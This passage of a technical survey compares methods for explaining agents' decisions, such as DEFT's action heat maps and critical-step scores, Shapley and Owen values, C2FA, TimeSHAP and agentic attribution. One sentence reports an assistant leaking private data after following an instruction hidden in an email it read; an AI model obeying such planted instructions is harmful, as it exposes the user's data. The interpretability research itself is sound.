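The mathematics shows what sharing does and doesn't guarantee. The effect of a pixel $x$ on each output is

$$\frac{\partial \hat\pi}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \hat\pi}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}.$$

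The factor $\partial h/\partial x$ comes from the backbone and is the same for both heads. The other factor describes how each head uses the backbone's output, and the two heads can use entirely different parts of it.

DEFT's design makes a useful experiment easy. Wang and colleagues use integrated gradients to explain only the Action Head's choice, but the same method could also explain the Mask Head's score. For NavGPT's wrong turn, one heat map would show which pixels led the surrogate to choose going downstairs, and the other which pixels made step 5 critical. If the first highlighted a lamp and the second the stairs, that would be a contradiction of the second kind defined earlier. Researchers could then measure how often such contradictions occur.

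None of the reported numbers measures agreement between the two explanations. RRD and Fidelity test the ranking, while insertion, deletion and µFidelity test the heat map. Two further scores compare the surrogates' paths with the agents'. The abstract's figure of 78 per cent alignment is the share of trials in which people found DEFT's explanations more intuitive than the alternative. The closest evidence of agreement is a single illustrated journey. At its critical step there were plants in more than one direction, and the heat map highlighted the correct one, near the stairs. The highlighted evidence is consistent with the step's importance, but one chosen example can't show how often the two explanations would agree.

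Adding up the heat map at each step and comparing the totals with the Mask Head's ranking would not measure the agreement between the two explanations very well. By completeness, each total is the surrogates' average confidence in the action with the real image minus their average confidence with the blank one. If the blank image left them undecided, the total could reach at most 1/2 with two possible moves, but 5/6 with six. Junctions with many exits would therefore tend to rank highly even if a wrong exit were easy to correct.

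### What the comparison with StateMask shows

Wang and colleagues attribute DEFT's lead over StateMask to the shared representation and the two-stage training. The StateMask baseline had no pre-training, so it had to learn to interpret the scenes while learning which steps mattered. DEFT's Mask Head started with a backbone that could already follow directions. With MapGPT, StateMask's RRD was 1.01, about the same as choosing at random. StateMask did well on the games that Cheng and colleagues tested, so its weak result with MapGPT may mean only that the baseline learned little about the buildings.

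An experiment could test whether DEFT's benefit comes from pre-training or from sharing a network with the heat map. It would give StateMask its own backbone, trained in the same way on the same agent but never used for a heat map. If StateMask then matched DEFT, the benefit would come from pre-training, and sharing would be unnecessary. DEFT may already be close to this setup. Its resource-use figures list four surrogates but only one Mask Head, so unless the Mask Head uses all four backbones, most of the heat map comes from networks that it doesn't share.

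The other baselines fit the argument less well, because the pair of methods that showed the alignment gap also took both its explanations from the surrogates. The value gap comes from the surrogate's critic, and Wang and colleagues ran SMDL on the surrogates too. They combined these two methods for the user study, where participants found the step and the heat map contradictory.

### Other networks with a shared representation

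Evidence from game-playing agents supports the same conclusion. Greydanus and colleagues found that different regions mattered for the action and for the value, even though the two outputs shared more than DEFT's heads do. One network computed both, with only the last layer separate. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the action heat map came to highlight the ball and paddle, while the value heat map highlighted the corner of the wall where the agent could dig a tunnel.

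In Space Invaders, the action map highlighted an alien when the agent started aiming, and the value map highlighted the same alien later, when a hit was about to bring a reward. This shows that two outputs of one network can depend on different evidence, or on the same evidence at different steps. The example doesn't match DEFT's situation exactly, because the state value doesn't measure how critical a step is.

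There may also be a reason to keep the representations separate. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that use one representation for both choosing actions and estimating values with agents that use a separate representation for each. On a set of video games, separating the representations reduced the information linking one moment to the next by 96 per cent in the action representation and increased it by 324 per cent in the value representation.

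Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The smallest representation that lets the agent choose correctly has only two states, "accept" and "reject". Representing how many parts are left would also help the agent predict the return. They argue that a single representation generally can't be optimal for both choosing actions and predicting returns. But their definition of optimal requires the representation to be as small as possible, and a large backbone can store information that only one head uses.

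DEFT's backbone is trained to imitate choices, so it might lose information about their consequences. Once frozen, it can't recover that information when the Mask Head needs it. The critic in the first stage probably reduces this risk, and the value gap's good results suggest that useful information about consequences survived.

### Later studies of navigation agents

No independent test of DEFT seems to have appeared since it was published in July 2026. Two studies from that autumn explain similar agents without citing DEFT, and both work on the agents' own networks instead of surrogates.

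Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, marked by hand the regions that mattered at 200 decision points. They compared integrated gradients with a method that blurs parts of the image and measures how far the planned path moves. For an agent called CorrectNav, 52 per cent of the pixels that integrated gradients ranked in the top 1 per cent fell inside the marked regions, compared with 66 per cent for blurring. Blurring also did better for the other three agents, though for one of them by only a percentage point, and its advantage mostly disappeared when they included half of the image. These results give some reason to try DEFT with a different kind of heat map, although agreement with people's markings doesn't prove that a map shows what the agent relied on.

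In another experiment, which bears more directly on the alignment gap, Makowski and colleagues blurred older images in the agents' memory and measured the effect on the next action and on the success of the journey. CorrectNav's actions were quite sensitive to the blurring, yet it kept the highest success rate. With 90 per cent of the images blurred, its success rate fell from 56 to 36 per cent, while that of AwareVLN, whose actions were less sensitive, fell from 58 to 16 per cent. The agents' sensitivities are hard to compare exactly because they plan different numbers of moves at a time. The researchers found no apparent correlation between sensitivity and success, and they suggest that success depends more on how well an agent can recover using other information. A heat map of the action doesn't measure that ability, whichever network produces the map.

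Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, found that some heat maps barely change during a journey. With an existing method, TAM, maps from different stages of the directions were 96.8 per cent similar. A map that looks almost the same at every step can't show what distinguished the critical step. Their own method traces the current action to earlier images as well as the latest one, and links each part of an image to the words in the directions. This reduced the similarity to 57.4 per cent. Measuring DEFT's heat maps the same way would show whether they change at the steps its Mask Head ranks highest.

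One of the failures Yao and colleagues examined resembles NavGPT's staircase. An agent's directions were to pass a stove on its way into the dining room, but it turned towards the stove instead. The heat map correctly highlighted the stove, while the attributions over the words were strong for "stove" and weak for "passing by". DEFT assigns attributions only to pixels, so in a case like this it could find the right step and the right object and still miss the mistake.

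### Training the two outputs to agree

Computer vision has already dealt with a version of this problem. Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, give the example of a system that detects a ball in part of an image while estimating that the same area is flat. At least one of the two predictions must be wrong. They found, as several earlier groups had, that making both predictions from a shared representation doesn't necessarily make them consistent, because ordinary training doesn't enforce consistency. They therefore added a term to the loss:

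$$L = |f_1(x) - y_1| + |g(f_1(x)) - f_2(x)| + |f_2(x) - y_2|.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two predictions from image $x$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the correct answers, and $g$ converts the first kind of prediction into the second. The outer terms train each prediction separately, and the middle term penalises disagreement between them. DEFT's two stages have something like the outer terms, but no comparable penalty for disagreement.

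Adding a middle term to DEFT would require a function $g$ that converts a heat map into a step score. Zamir and colleagues could learn such functions because their outputs describe the same scene. The depth at every point in an image, for instance, determines which way each surface faces. But a heat map of an action doesn't determine how much the step matters, since the fork and the door have equally strong evidence but step scores of 0 and 1. Training the two outputs to agree without giving them a common target would make at least one of them wrong.

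## The view that feature scores should add up to step scores

When both levels do have a common target, addition is an obvious way to convert one into the other. On this view, a heat map and a ranking of steps are one account at two resolutions, much as a hotel bill gives a total for each day and the charges behind it. Yoshikawa, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property*, write the requirement as

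$$\alpha_j = \sum_{d=1}^{D_j} \beta_{jd},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the score of the $j$-th large part of the input, $\beta_{jd}$ is the score of the $d$-th small part inside it, and $D_j$ is the number of small parts. In their work, the large parts are images or sentences and the small parts are regions or words. For an agent, they would be steps and the features observed at each step.

If NavGPT's feature scores added up to its step scores, summing the heat map at each step would reproduce the ranking of steps, and the two explanations could never point to different steps. They could still give the wrong reason for a step, because the sum would be correct even if all of step 5's credit went to a lamp instead of a staircase.

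### How ordinary Shapley values reverse a ranking

Shapley values always add up to the total for the whole episode, so they might seem to guarantee the consistency property. But the scores within a step needn't add up to the score of that step. Suppose a robot reads a street name ($a_1$) and a house number ($a_2$) at step A, and a door code ($b_1$) at step B. It earns 0.9 if it has all three, plus 0.1 if it has the door code, with or without the others:

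$$v(S) = 0.9\,[a_1, a_2, b_1 \in S] + 0.1\,[b_1 \in S].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much each feature adds to the payoff when it joins, for every order in which the features can join.

| Order of joining | $a_1$ adds | $a_2$ adds | $b_1$ adds | Are step A's features next to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2, b_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
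| $a_2, a_1, b_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| $a_1, b_1, a_2$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| $a_2, b_1, a_1$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| $b_1, a_1, a_2$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| $b_1, a_2, a_1$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |

Averaging all six rows gives scores of 0.3 for $a_1$, 0.3 for $a_2$ and 0.4 for $b_1$. Step A therefore totals 0.6 and step B 0.4, so an engineer would look at step A first.

Now suppose each step joins as a single player, which gives group Shapley values. If A joins first, it adds nothing and B then adds 1.0. If B joins first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.9. The averages are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, so the engineer would look at step B first. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same payoff and the same replacement.

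The reversal happens because the 0.9 requires all three features, and ordinary Shapley values divide it equally among them. Step A has two of the three, so it gets two thirds. If someone described step A with nine features instead, all of them necessary, its total would rise from 0.6 to 0.81. A navigation agent's cluttered rooms could therefore look more important than its bare staircases just because they are described with more features.

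*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that the summed and whole-group scores agree when the groups are statistically independent and the model's output is a sum of separate contributions from each group. In the example, both calculations give the 0.1 to step B, and they differ only on the 0.9, which depends on both steps. Agents' steps often depend on each other in this way, since a mistake matters much less if the next step corrects it.

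### The Owen value

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, repairs the mismatch by keeping each group together. As *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it, the groups first play a game among themselves, and the members of each group then play a second game to share what their group received. For feature $i$ in step $j$, the formula is

$$\text{Ow}_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T} \frac{r!\,(m-r-1)!}{m!}\,\frac{t!\,(s_j-t-1)!}{s_j!}\,\big[v(Q \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q \cup T)\big].$$

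Here $R$ runs over the sets of other steps that could already be present, $Q$ contains all the features of the steps in $R$, and $T$ runs over the sets of features from step $j$ that could be present without $i$. $R$ contains $r$ steps and $T$ contains $t$ features. There are $m$ steps in total, and step $j$ has $s_j$ features.

In the example, this means deleting the two rows of the table in which the door code comes between the street name and the house number. The remaining four rows average 0.225 for $a_1$, 0.225 for $a_2$ and 0.55 for $b_1$. The feature scores for step A now add up to 0.45, its score as a whole step.

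Miroshnikov and colleagues call this the quotient game property, and *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) calls it "two-level coherence". The Owen value also requires less computation. With six steps and ten objects per step, exact Shapley values involve $2^{60}$ combinations of features, but the Owen value of one object involves about $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

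*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives a practical reason to score groups as wholes. The group Shapley value, which does this, avoids two problems with adding up the Shapley values of a group's features. In one example, a model uses income and two counts of late payments to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. One count covers payments less than three months late, and the other covers payments more than three months late. The Shapley values of the two counts give the payment history a summed score of about 1/2. If the lender replaces the first count with the total number of late payments, the summed score rises to about 2/3, although the borrower and the predicted risk are the same. In another example, extra late payments lower the summed score of the payment history from about 1.3 to 1.2.

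A method can have the consistency property and still credit the wrong feature within a step. Miroshnikov and colleagues discuss one such method, the two-step Shapley value, which scores each step's features separately from the other steps and then divides the rest of the step's score equally among them. Suppose the robot earned 0.9 for having both the street name and the door code, and didn't need the house number. The Owen value would give the street name 0.45 and the house number nothing, while the two-step Shapley value would give them 0.225 each. Both pairs of scores add up to the step's 0.45, but only the Owen value shows that the house number was irrelevant.

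### Two consistent answers with opposite rankings

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, fix the mismatch in the opposite direction. They study how to pay suppliers of training data and point out that, under group Shapley values, a supplier could raise its total payment by splitting its data among shell companies. The same thing can happen with steps. If a log recorded the street name and the house number as two separate steps, step B's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.4, although nothing about step B had changed.

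Lee and colleagues therefore require that a group's score not depend on how anyone divides up the rest. They prove that adding up the ordinary Shapley values of the group's members is the only method that satisfies both this requirement and four standard axioms. In the robot example, this method gives 0.6 to step A and 0.4 to step B. So two principled methods produce feature scores that add up to their step scores, but they rank the steps in opposite orders.

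The better choice depends on whether steps or features are the more natural unit. It makes sense for Lee and colleagues to start from individual data points, because a data supplier can't easily redefine what counts as one. Pixels are a poor starting point because a sharper camera produces more of them. The environment usually fixes a navigation agent's steps, which favours the Owen value.

For language-model agents, neither unit is fixed. A step could be a whole reply or a single tool call, and a feature could be a sentence or a word. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of agents' replies in conversations, found that attention-based methods did better with sentences, because a single function word with a high attention weight could otherwise dominate. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, show that the Owen value's effectiveness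 on images also depends critically on how the images are divided into regions.

Whether to add the scores at all is also open to question. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages word scores to get a sentence's score. A sentence of ten words scoring 0.05 each has a higher total than a sentence of two words scoring 0.2 each (0.5 versus 0.4), but a lower average.

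Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, reject scoring a group either by adding up its members' scores or by treating it as one player. In their example, the first two of four people together produce one unit of a good, and the last two together produce another. Both methods give a score of 1 to the first pair and to a mixed pair of the first and third people. But removing the first pair loses one unit, while removing the mixed pair loses both.

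Their alternative removes the members one at a time and adds up the losses in Shapley value. In the robot example, removing the street name loses 0.3 and leaves the house number with a value of 0, so step A scores 0.3 and step B scores 0.4. Step A's feature scores add up to 0.6, twice the step's score. This is a reasonable measure of how much damage losing a step would do, but it violates the consistency property because the two features are useful only together.

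### How C2FA fits both levels together

Yoshikawa and colleagues' method, C2FA (Consistent Two-level Feature Attribution), estimates the two sets of scores together. It builds on LIME, which deletes random parts of an input, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear surrogate to the results. C2FA fits two of these:

$$e^{H}(z) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j z_j, \qquad e^{L}(z) = \sum_{j}\sum_{d} \beta_{jd}\, z_{jd}.$$

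Each $z$ is 1 if a part is present and 0 if C2FA has deleted it. The first surrogate predicts what happens when whole sentences disappear, for example, and the second what happens when single words do. C2FA then solves

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; L_H(\alpha) + L_L(\beta) + \lambda_H \Omega_H(\alpha) + \lambda_L \Omega_L(\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_j = \sum_{d} \beta_{jd},$$

where $L_H$ and $L_L$ are the surrogates' squared prediction errors and the $\Omega$ terms penalise large scores. Without the constraint, this would be two separate LIME calculations. The algorithm alternates between updating the $\alpha$ scores and updating the $\beta$ scores, with a penalty on the gap between them, until the gap almost disappears.

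Yoshikawa and colleagues give two reasons why separate estimates conflict. First, each deletion requires another call to the model, which may cost money, so both sets of scores come from too few queries and are noisy. Second, a model may react differently to large and small deletions. A review is still readable with one sentence missing, but with every third word missing it is unlike anything in the training data.

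A third reason is that a linear surrogate can't represent a payoff that requires several things at once. This makes two separate linear fits conflict in the robot example, even though there are only eight combinations of features, few enough to try them all, and deletions don't have strange effects on the payoff. If every combination has equal weight and there is no penalty on large scores, the whole-step fit gives 0.3 to step A and 0.4 to step B. The feature fit reverses the ranking, giving 0.225 to step A and about 0.213 to step B.

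Adding the constraint makes the two levels agree on scores of about 0.257 for step A and 0.271 for step B. But trying each combination of features three times instead of once changes the scores to about 0.240 and 0.237, which puts step A first. The ranking therefore depends on how many queries go to each level. The two scores also add up to only about half of the payoff of 1 that the robot earns with everything present. C2FA's figures would differ because it gives more weight to inputs with fewer deletions, but its surrogates are linear too.

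Yoshikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may get worse when the consistency property doesn't really hold. They recommend monitoring the two prediction errors, which would probably stay high then. That seems a better test than checking whether the scores add up, because the constraint makes them add up regardless.

### What the experiments with C2FA found

Yoshikawa and colleagues tested C2FA on two classifiers. The first decides, with 94.5 per cent accuracy, whether any photograph in a set of three to five contains a cat. The large parts are the photographs and the small parts are regions within them. Because the location of each cat is known, the researchers could check whether the scores were correct as well as whether they matched the model's behaviour. The second classifier is a language model that decides whether an Amazon review is positive or negative.

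They measured consistency in two ways. The first is the squared difference between each large part's score and the sum of its small parts' scores. The second is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring small part lies inside the highest-scoring large part, which is similar to checking whether the brightest spot across all the heat maps falls within the most critical step.

The C2FA paper compares its method with separate LIME calculations and with two simpler ways to make the scores add up. The bottom-up version runs LIME on the small parts and adds up the results. The top-down version runs LIME on the large parts, draws the small parts' scores at random, and then changes one of them to make the total correct.

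On the photographs, C2FA was the most accurate method at both levels when few queries were available. With 50 queries for the regions, it located cats about as well as the next-best methods did with 150. Its squared difference was close to zero, and its highest-scoring region was in its highest-scoring photograph more often than with any other method. In one example, separate LIME calculations scored the right photograph highest but also gave high scores to regions of photographs without a cat.

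The advantage was smaller with more queries. With 20 queries for the photographs instead of 5, every method except the bottom-up one ranked them equally well. This suggests the constraint helps mainly by combining information from two noisy estimates.

The results for the reviews were more mixed. C2FA was the best at scoring words. MILLI, a method designed for scoring large parts, was better at scoring sentences when 50 queries went to the sentences. With only 5 sentence queries, C2FA needed at least 200 word-level queries to beat MILLI. The bottom-up version also did slightly better than C2FA on the second consistency measure with 100 or fewer word-level queries.

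The two simpler versions show that doing well on the first consistency measure is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Both have a squared difference of zero, yet the bottom-up version was usually less accurate than C2FA, and the top-down version's small scores are essentially random. If a photograph with ten regions scores 0.5, the top-down version gives nine regions about 0.5 each and the last about −4. These add up to 0.5, but they contain no information about where the cat is. A stronger comparison would have divided each photograph's score sensibly among its regions, as the Owen value does.

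### Events, features and cells in TimeSHAP

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, apply Shapley values to a model that reads a bank customer's history and estimates whether someone has taken over the account. The history is a table with a column for each event, such as a login or a payment, and a row for each feature, such as the amount or the customer's age. TimeSHAP calculates three kinds of score:

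- For an event, it replaces the whole column with average values from the training data.
- For a feature, it replaces the whole row, so that the feature is missing from every event.
- For a cell, it replaces one feature of one event.

The event scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real history and its output for an average one, and so do the feature scores. All three calculations have the same target and use the same kind of replacement, so TimeSHAP ought to be a favourable case for the consistency property.

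But each calculation is a separate game with its own players, so the scores of the cells within an event need not add up to that event's score. In one fraud case, an event four places before the current payment scored 0.48. Bento and colleagues report 0.274 for its most important cell, 0.091 for its event type and 0.153 for its less important features combined. These add up to 0.518, not counting any other important features that TimeSHAP may have scored separately. The gap is small, but it is the same kind of mismatch as the one between 0.6 and 0.45 for step A.

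TimeSHAP also groups events and cells to save computation. It merges the oldest events into one player as long as their combined score stays below a threshold, which reduced this customer's 286 events to 9. It scores a cell individually only if both its event and its feature are important, and groups the rest. The scores could therefore depend partly on the threshold, although events that contribute almost nothing probably don't distort the other scores much.

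If each event is treated as a group of cells, the Owen value could make the cell scores add up to the event scores. The same cell scores would generally not add up to the feature scores, because each cell belongs to both an event and a feature. Even a table that added up in both directions might be wrong. If two events and two features all have scores of 0.5, a table with 0.5 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the others gives the correct totals. So does a table with 0.5 in the other two cells instead, although it attributes the decision to entirely different evidence.

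### Adding up scores that measure different things

Forcing feature scores to add up to the step score would distort them when the two kinds of score have different targets, just as training DEFT's two outputs to agree would. For the delivery robot, a compromise halfway between the original scores would give the sign and the step 0.25 each at the fork. The turn would then seem to affect the delivery, and the sign's influence on the turn would look half as strong as it is. On the bridge, both scores would be 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that the railings keep the robot on course. The outcome scores in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* avoid this problem because they have the same target as the step score.

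### Agents

C2FA has been tested only on image and text classifiers, and nobody seems to have applied it to an agent. The closest work uses similar sums to train language-model agents rather than to explain them. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses a form of the Owen value to divide the reward for a piece of generated text among its segments.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, assign credit both to an agent's whole replies and to the tokens (words or parts of words) within them. They calculate the two separately and then combine them:

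$$\text{credit of token} = A^{\text{turn}} + c\,\big(A^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}}\big).$$

$A^{\text{turn}}$ is the reply's credit, $A^{\text{tok}}$ is the token's original credit, the bar denotes the average over the reply, and $c$ sets how much the differences between tokens count. If a reply has a credit of 0.6 and its three tokens have original credits of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then with $c = 1$ the tokens get 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.6. The new token credits always average to the reply's credit, and the original token credits determine only how it is distributed.

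In tests on household tasks and online shopping, agents trained with both kinds of credit succeeded more often than agents trained with either alone. This is some evidence that the two levels contain different information, but it doesn't show that the credits are accurate explanations, because a training signal can be useful on average and still be wrong about a particular reply. The two levels also have slightly different targets, because VETTA discounts later rewards when it scores replies but not when it scores tokens.

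Applying C2FA or the Owen value to an agent such as NavGPT would raise a problem that doesn't arise with classifiers. Deleting a word from a review leaves the other words unchanged, but deleting the staircase from the description at step 5 may send NavGPT into a different room, where it sees new objects instead of the ones it would have seen at step 6. The list of features changes during the calculation, so it isn't clear which scores should add up.

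An engineer could avoid this by keeping the recorded journey fixed and explaining only the final choice, much as TimeSHAP explains one prediction from a fixed history. Earlier steps would then count only as information in NavGPT's memory. Step 5 was critical mainly because it took NavGPT to the wrong floor, and its score would leave that effect out.

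## The view that the step should be found first and the evidence second

A simpler way to stop the two explanations from pointing to different steps is for an engineer to rank the steps first and look for evidence only in the top few. For NavGPT's failed journey, the ranking might select step 5, and the engineer would then search only what the agent received at that step. TimeSHAP similarly scores a cell individually only if its event is important.

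### Right step, wrong feature

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) made the experimental case for finding the step first and the evidence second. They tested heat maps on synthetic data in which they had planted the signal, so they knew which steps and features mattered.

Each example was a table of 50 features over 50 time steps, filled with random values. In most of the datasets, the researchers chose some cells, added 1 to them in one class of examples and subtracted 1 in the other, and trained a network to tell the classes apart. The chosen cells were either a box in the middle of the table, a box whose position varied between examples, most features during a short window ("rare time"), or a few features at most time steps ("rare feature"). The researchers made 70 datasets by varying the layout and the random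 process that generated the other values. They tested four networks (two recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer) and ten explanation methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values. The main results come from networks that classified more than 95 per cent of examples correctly.

Ismail and colleagues compared the heat maps with the planted signal using two measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the high-ranked heat that falls on informative cells. Recall is the share of the heat on informative cells that the method ranked highly. They also calculated each measure separately for steps and for features, counting a step as informative if any of its features was.

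The methods did better on steps than on features. Within an informative step, recall was very high and precision very low, because a map that marked one feature tended to mark nearly all the others too. For the delivery robot, such a heat map would correctly highlight the door, but it would highlight the light, the doorknob and the floor equally.

The type of network affected the results more than the explanation method did. When an image network received the same tables as pictures, its maps separated the informative features from the rest. The maps were also clear when the researchers rearranged the data into one long series with a single feature. They were less clear when a network handled time and features as separate dimensions, and Ismail and colleagues left the mathematical reason open.

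A network doesn't need every informative cell, so a heat map that misses some may still describe the network accurately. Highlighting uninformative cells is harder to justify, because their values had nothing to do with the class.

### Rescaling a heat map in two steps

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any existing heat map $R(X)$ for an input $X$:

1. Set every feature at step $t$ to zero, draw the heat map again, and add up the absolute changes across the whole map. This is the step's time relevance. Repeat for every step.
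2. Drop the steps whose time relevance is below a threshold.
3. In each remaining step, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This is the feature relevance.
4. Multiply the two.

In symbols, the score of feature $i$ at step $t$ is

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t} = \lVert R(X) - R(X_{-t}) \rVert_1 \times \lVert R(X) - R(X_{-(i,t)}) \rVert_1,$$

where $X_{-t}$ is the input without step $t$, and $X_{-(i,t)}$ is the input without feature $i$ at that step.

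For the temporal convolutional network, rescaling plain gradients raised the combined score for precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 with the box in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 with the moving box. The best unmodified method scored 0.344 and 0.288, respectively. Precision after rescaling was only 0.381 and 0.326, so most of the importance assigned to the top-ranked inputs still fell on noise.

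Rescaling also takes a lot of computation. Scoring every cell of a 50-by-50 table takes about 2,550 extra heat maps, or about 300 if the threshold keeps a tenth of the steps. A faster version scores each step once and each feature once, then multiplies the results, so it needs only 100. But its scores don't show which feature mattered at which step. If temperature matters only at step 1 and pressure matters equally but only at step 2, the faster version gives both features the same score at both steps.

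Both versions measure how much the heat map changes, without using the model's output. In a purely linear model, the gradient is the same for every input, so removing a step leaves the gradient map unchanged and every rescaled score is zero, even for the features that decide the output. Networks aren't linear, but a low score could still reflect a stable map rather than an unimportant step. Rescaling also failed to improve SmoothGrad, a method that adds random noise to the input, probably because the noise changes the map by itself.

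### Later work on time series

Later papers have mostly accepted the diagnosis. *TempShap* (2026), which presents a method for explaining forecasts, still cites the confusion between time and features as a weakness of heat maps. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) objects that rescaling still produces a flat map, which gives each cell a number but doesn't group the cells into meaningful patterns.

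*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) planted signals in single-feature series and compared two ways of judging a heat map, against the signal's location and by how the model reacted to altered inputs. Changing only the height or length of the signal could make the two classes score very differently. The parts of the series that most affected the model weren't always the parts that carried the signal. Precision against a planted signal is therefore an imperfect measure of what a network uses. Because each series had only one feature, the study couldn't check whether methods find steps more easily than features.

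### Messages first, then sentences

The history of a language-model agent consists of messages, tool results, retrieved memories and the agent's own reasoning. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal this history to the model one part at a time and record how much each part raises the likelihood of the final action $a$:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}),$$

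where $C_i$ is the $i$-th part. They call this approach agentic attribution. The parts with the largest gains go on to a second stage, which gives each sentence $s$ two scores. "Drop" is the fall in log-likelihood when the sentence is missing, and "hold" compares the likelihood given the sentence alone with the likelihood given the whole history up to that part. The likelihood given the whole history appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels when they add the scores:

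$$\text{drop}(s) + \text{hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i} \setminus s).$$

A sentence therefore scores highly if it makes the action more likely by itself than everything else up to that point does without it.

In one example, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The top-ranked sentence in that message was about the $800 the user had earned with the laptop's help. In another run, an assistant leaked private data, and the method traced the leak first to an email the assistant had read and then to an instruction hidden in it.

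The numerical test used eight runs of an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B, seven of which the researchers designed themselves. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have led to each action, and only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct 93.75 per cent of the time, compared with 81.25 per cent for removing sentences one by one. These percentages match 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. The test also searched only the parts that the first stage had selected, so it doesn't show whether those were the right parts.

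### Weighting earlier views instead of selecting them

The stage-aware method of Yao and colleagues uses a softer first stage for navigation agents. Suppose the directions are to walk past a pool table and stop in front of a television. When the agent stops, an earlier view of the television may be relevant, but a view of the pool table belongs to a part of the directions the agent has already completed.

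For each view, the method calculates how the attribution divides among the words of the directions, then takes the average position of those words. The result, $\mu_t$, runs from 0 for the first word to 1 for the last. Earlier views then receive weights according to how close they are to the current view, $\mu_T$:

$$\gamma_t \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\mu_T - \mu_t|}{0.25}\right).$$

If the current view has a position of 0.8 and two earlier views have positions of 0.75 and 0.2, the one at 0.75 gets 90 per cent of the weight and the one at 0.2 gets 10 per cent. An average position can mislead, though, because a view that relates equally to the first and last words gets 0.5, the same as a view that relates only to the middle.

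The method uses these weights to combine the word shares of the earlier views, and multiplies each word's contribution to the current heat map by

$$0.7 + 0.3\,\bar p(i),$$

where $\bar p(i)$ is word $i$'s combined share. The shares add up to 1, so this usually changes little. A word with 30 per cent of the support is multiplied by 0.79 and a word with none by 0.7, a difference of about 13 per cent. A final step filters out isolated bright spots unless they have a strong link to a particular word.

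Yao and colleagues measured faithfulness by hiding the highlighted regions, recording how much less likely the chosen action became, and subtracting the average effect of hiding random regions. With the agent NaVILA on the Room-to-Room directions, the full method scored 32.0 and Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, scored 17.7. But the method scored 26.6 without either the stage weights or the filter. Adding only the stage weights raised this to 27.8, and adding only the filter raised it to 30.8. On a second set of directions, the full method and Grad-CAM almost tied, at 28.5 and 27.8. The full method had a clearer advantage there in precision, with 42.4 per cent to Grad-CAM's 28.6. Precision measures overlap with objects relevant to the directions, but an agent that ignores its directions could look at quite different objects.

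These results give little evidence that finding the right moment is what improves the heat map. But the small effect of the stage weights also limits the harm they can do, since a badly weighted view can't remove anything from the current map.

### Errors in the first stage

A method that selects steps outright has no such protection. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested the likelihood gain on 1,349 agent runs, each labelled with the main cause of the agent's behaviour. The gain ranked that cause first in 36.9 per cent of runs. Leave-one-out, which removes each part in turn, did so in 53.7 per cent. If the 36.9 per cent and Qian and colleagues' 93.75 per cent for sentences applied to the same runs, a method that kept only the part with the highest gain would find the right sentence about 35 per cent of the time.

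The gain scored higher than leave-one-out for actions that carried out the user's task (62.1 against 37.2 per cent), but much lower for refusals of unsafe requests (15.4 against 69.7 per cent). Both methods had more trouble when other parts came between the cause and the action. Language models helped to write the labels, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible causes, so these figures may be somewhat too low.

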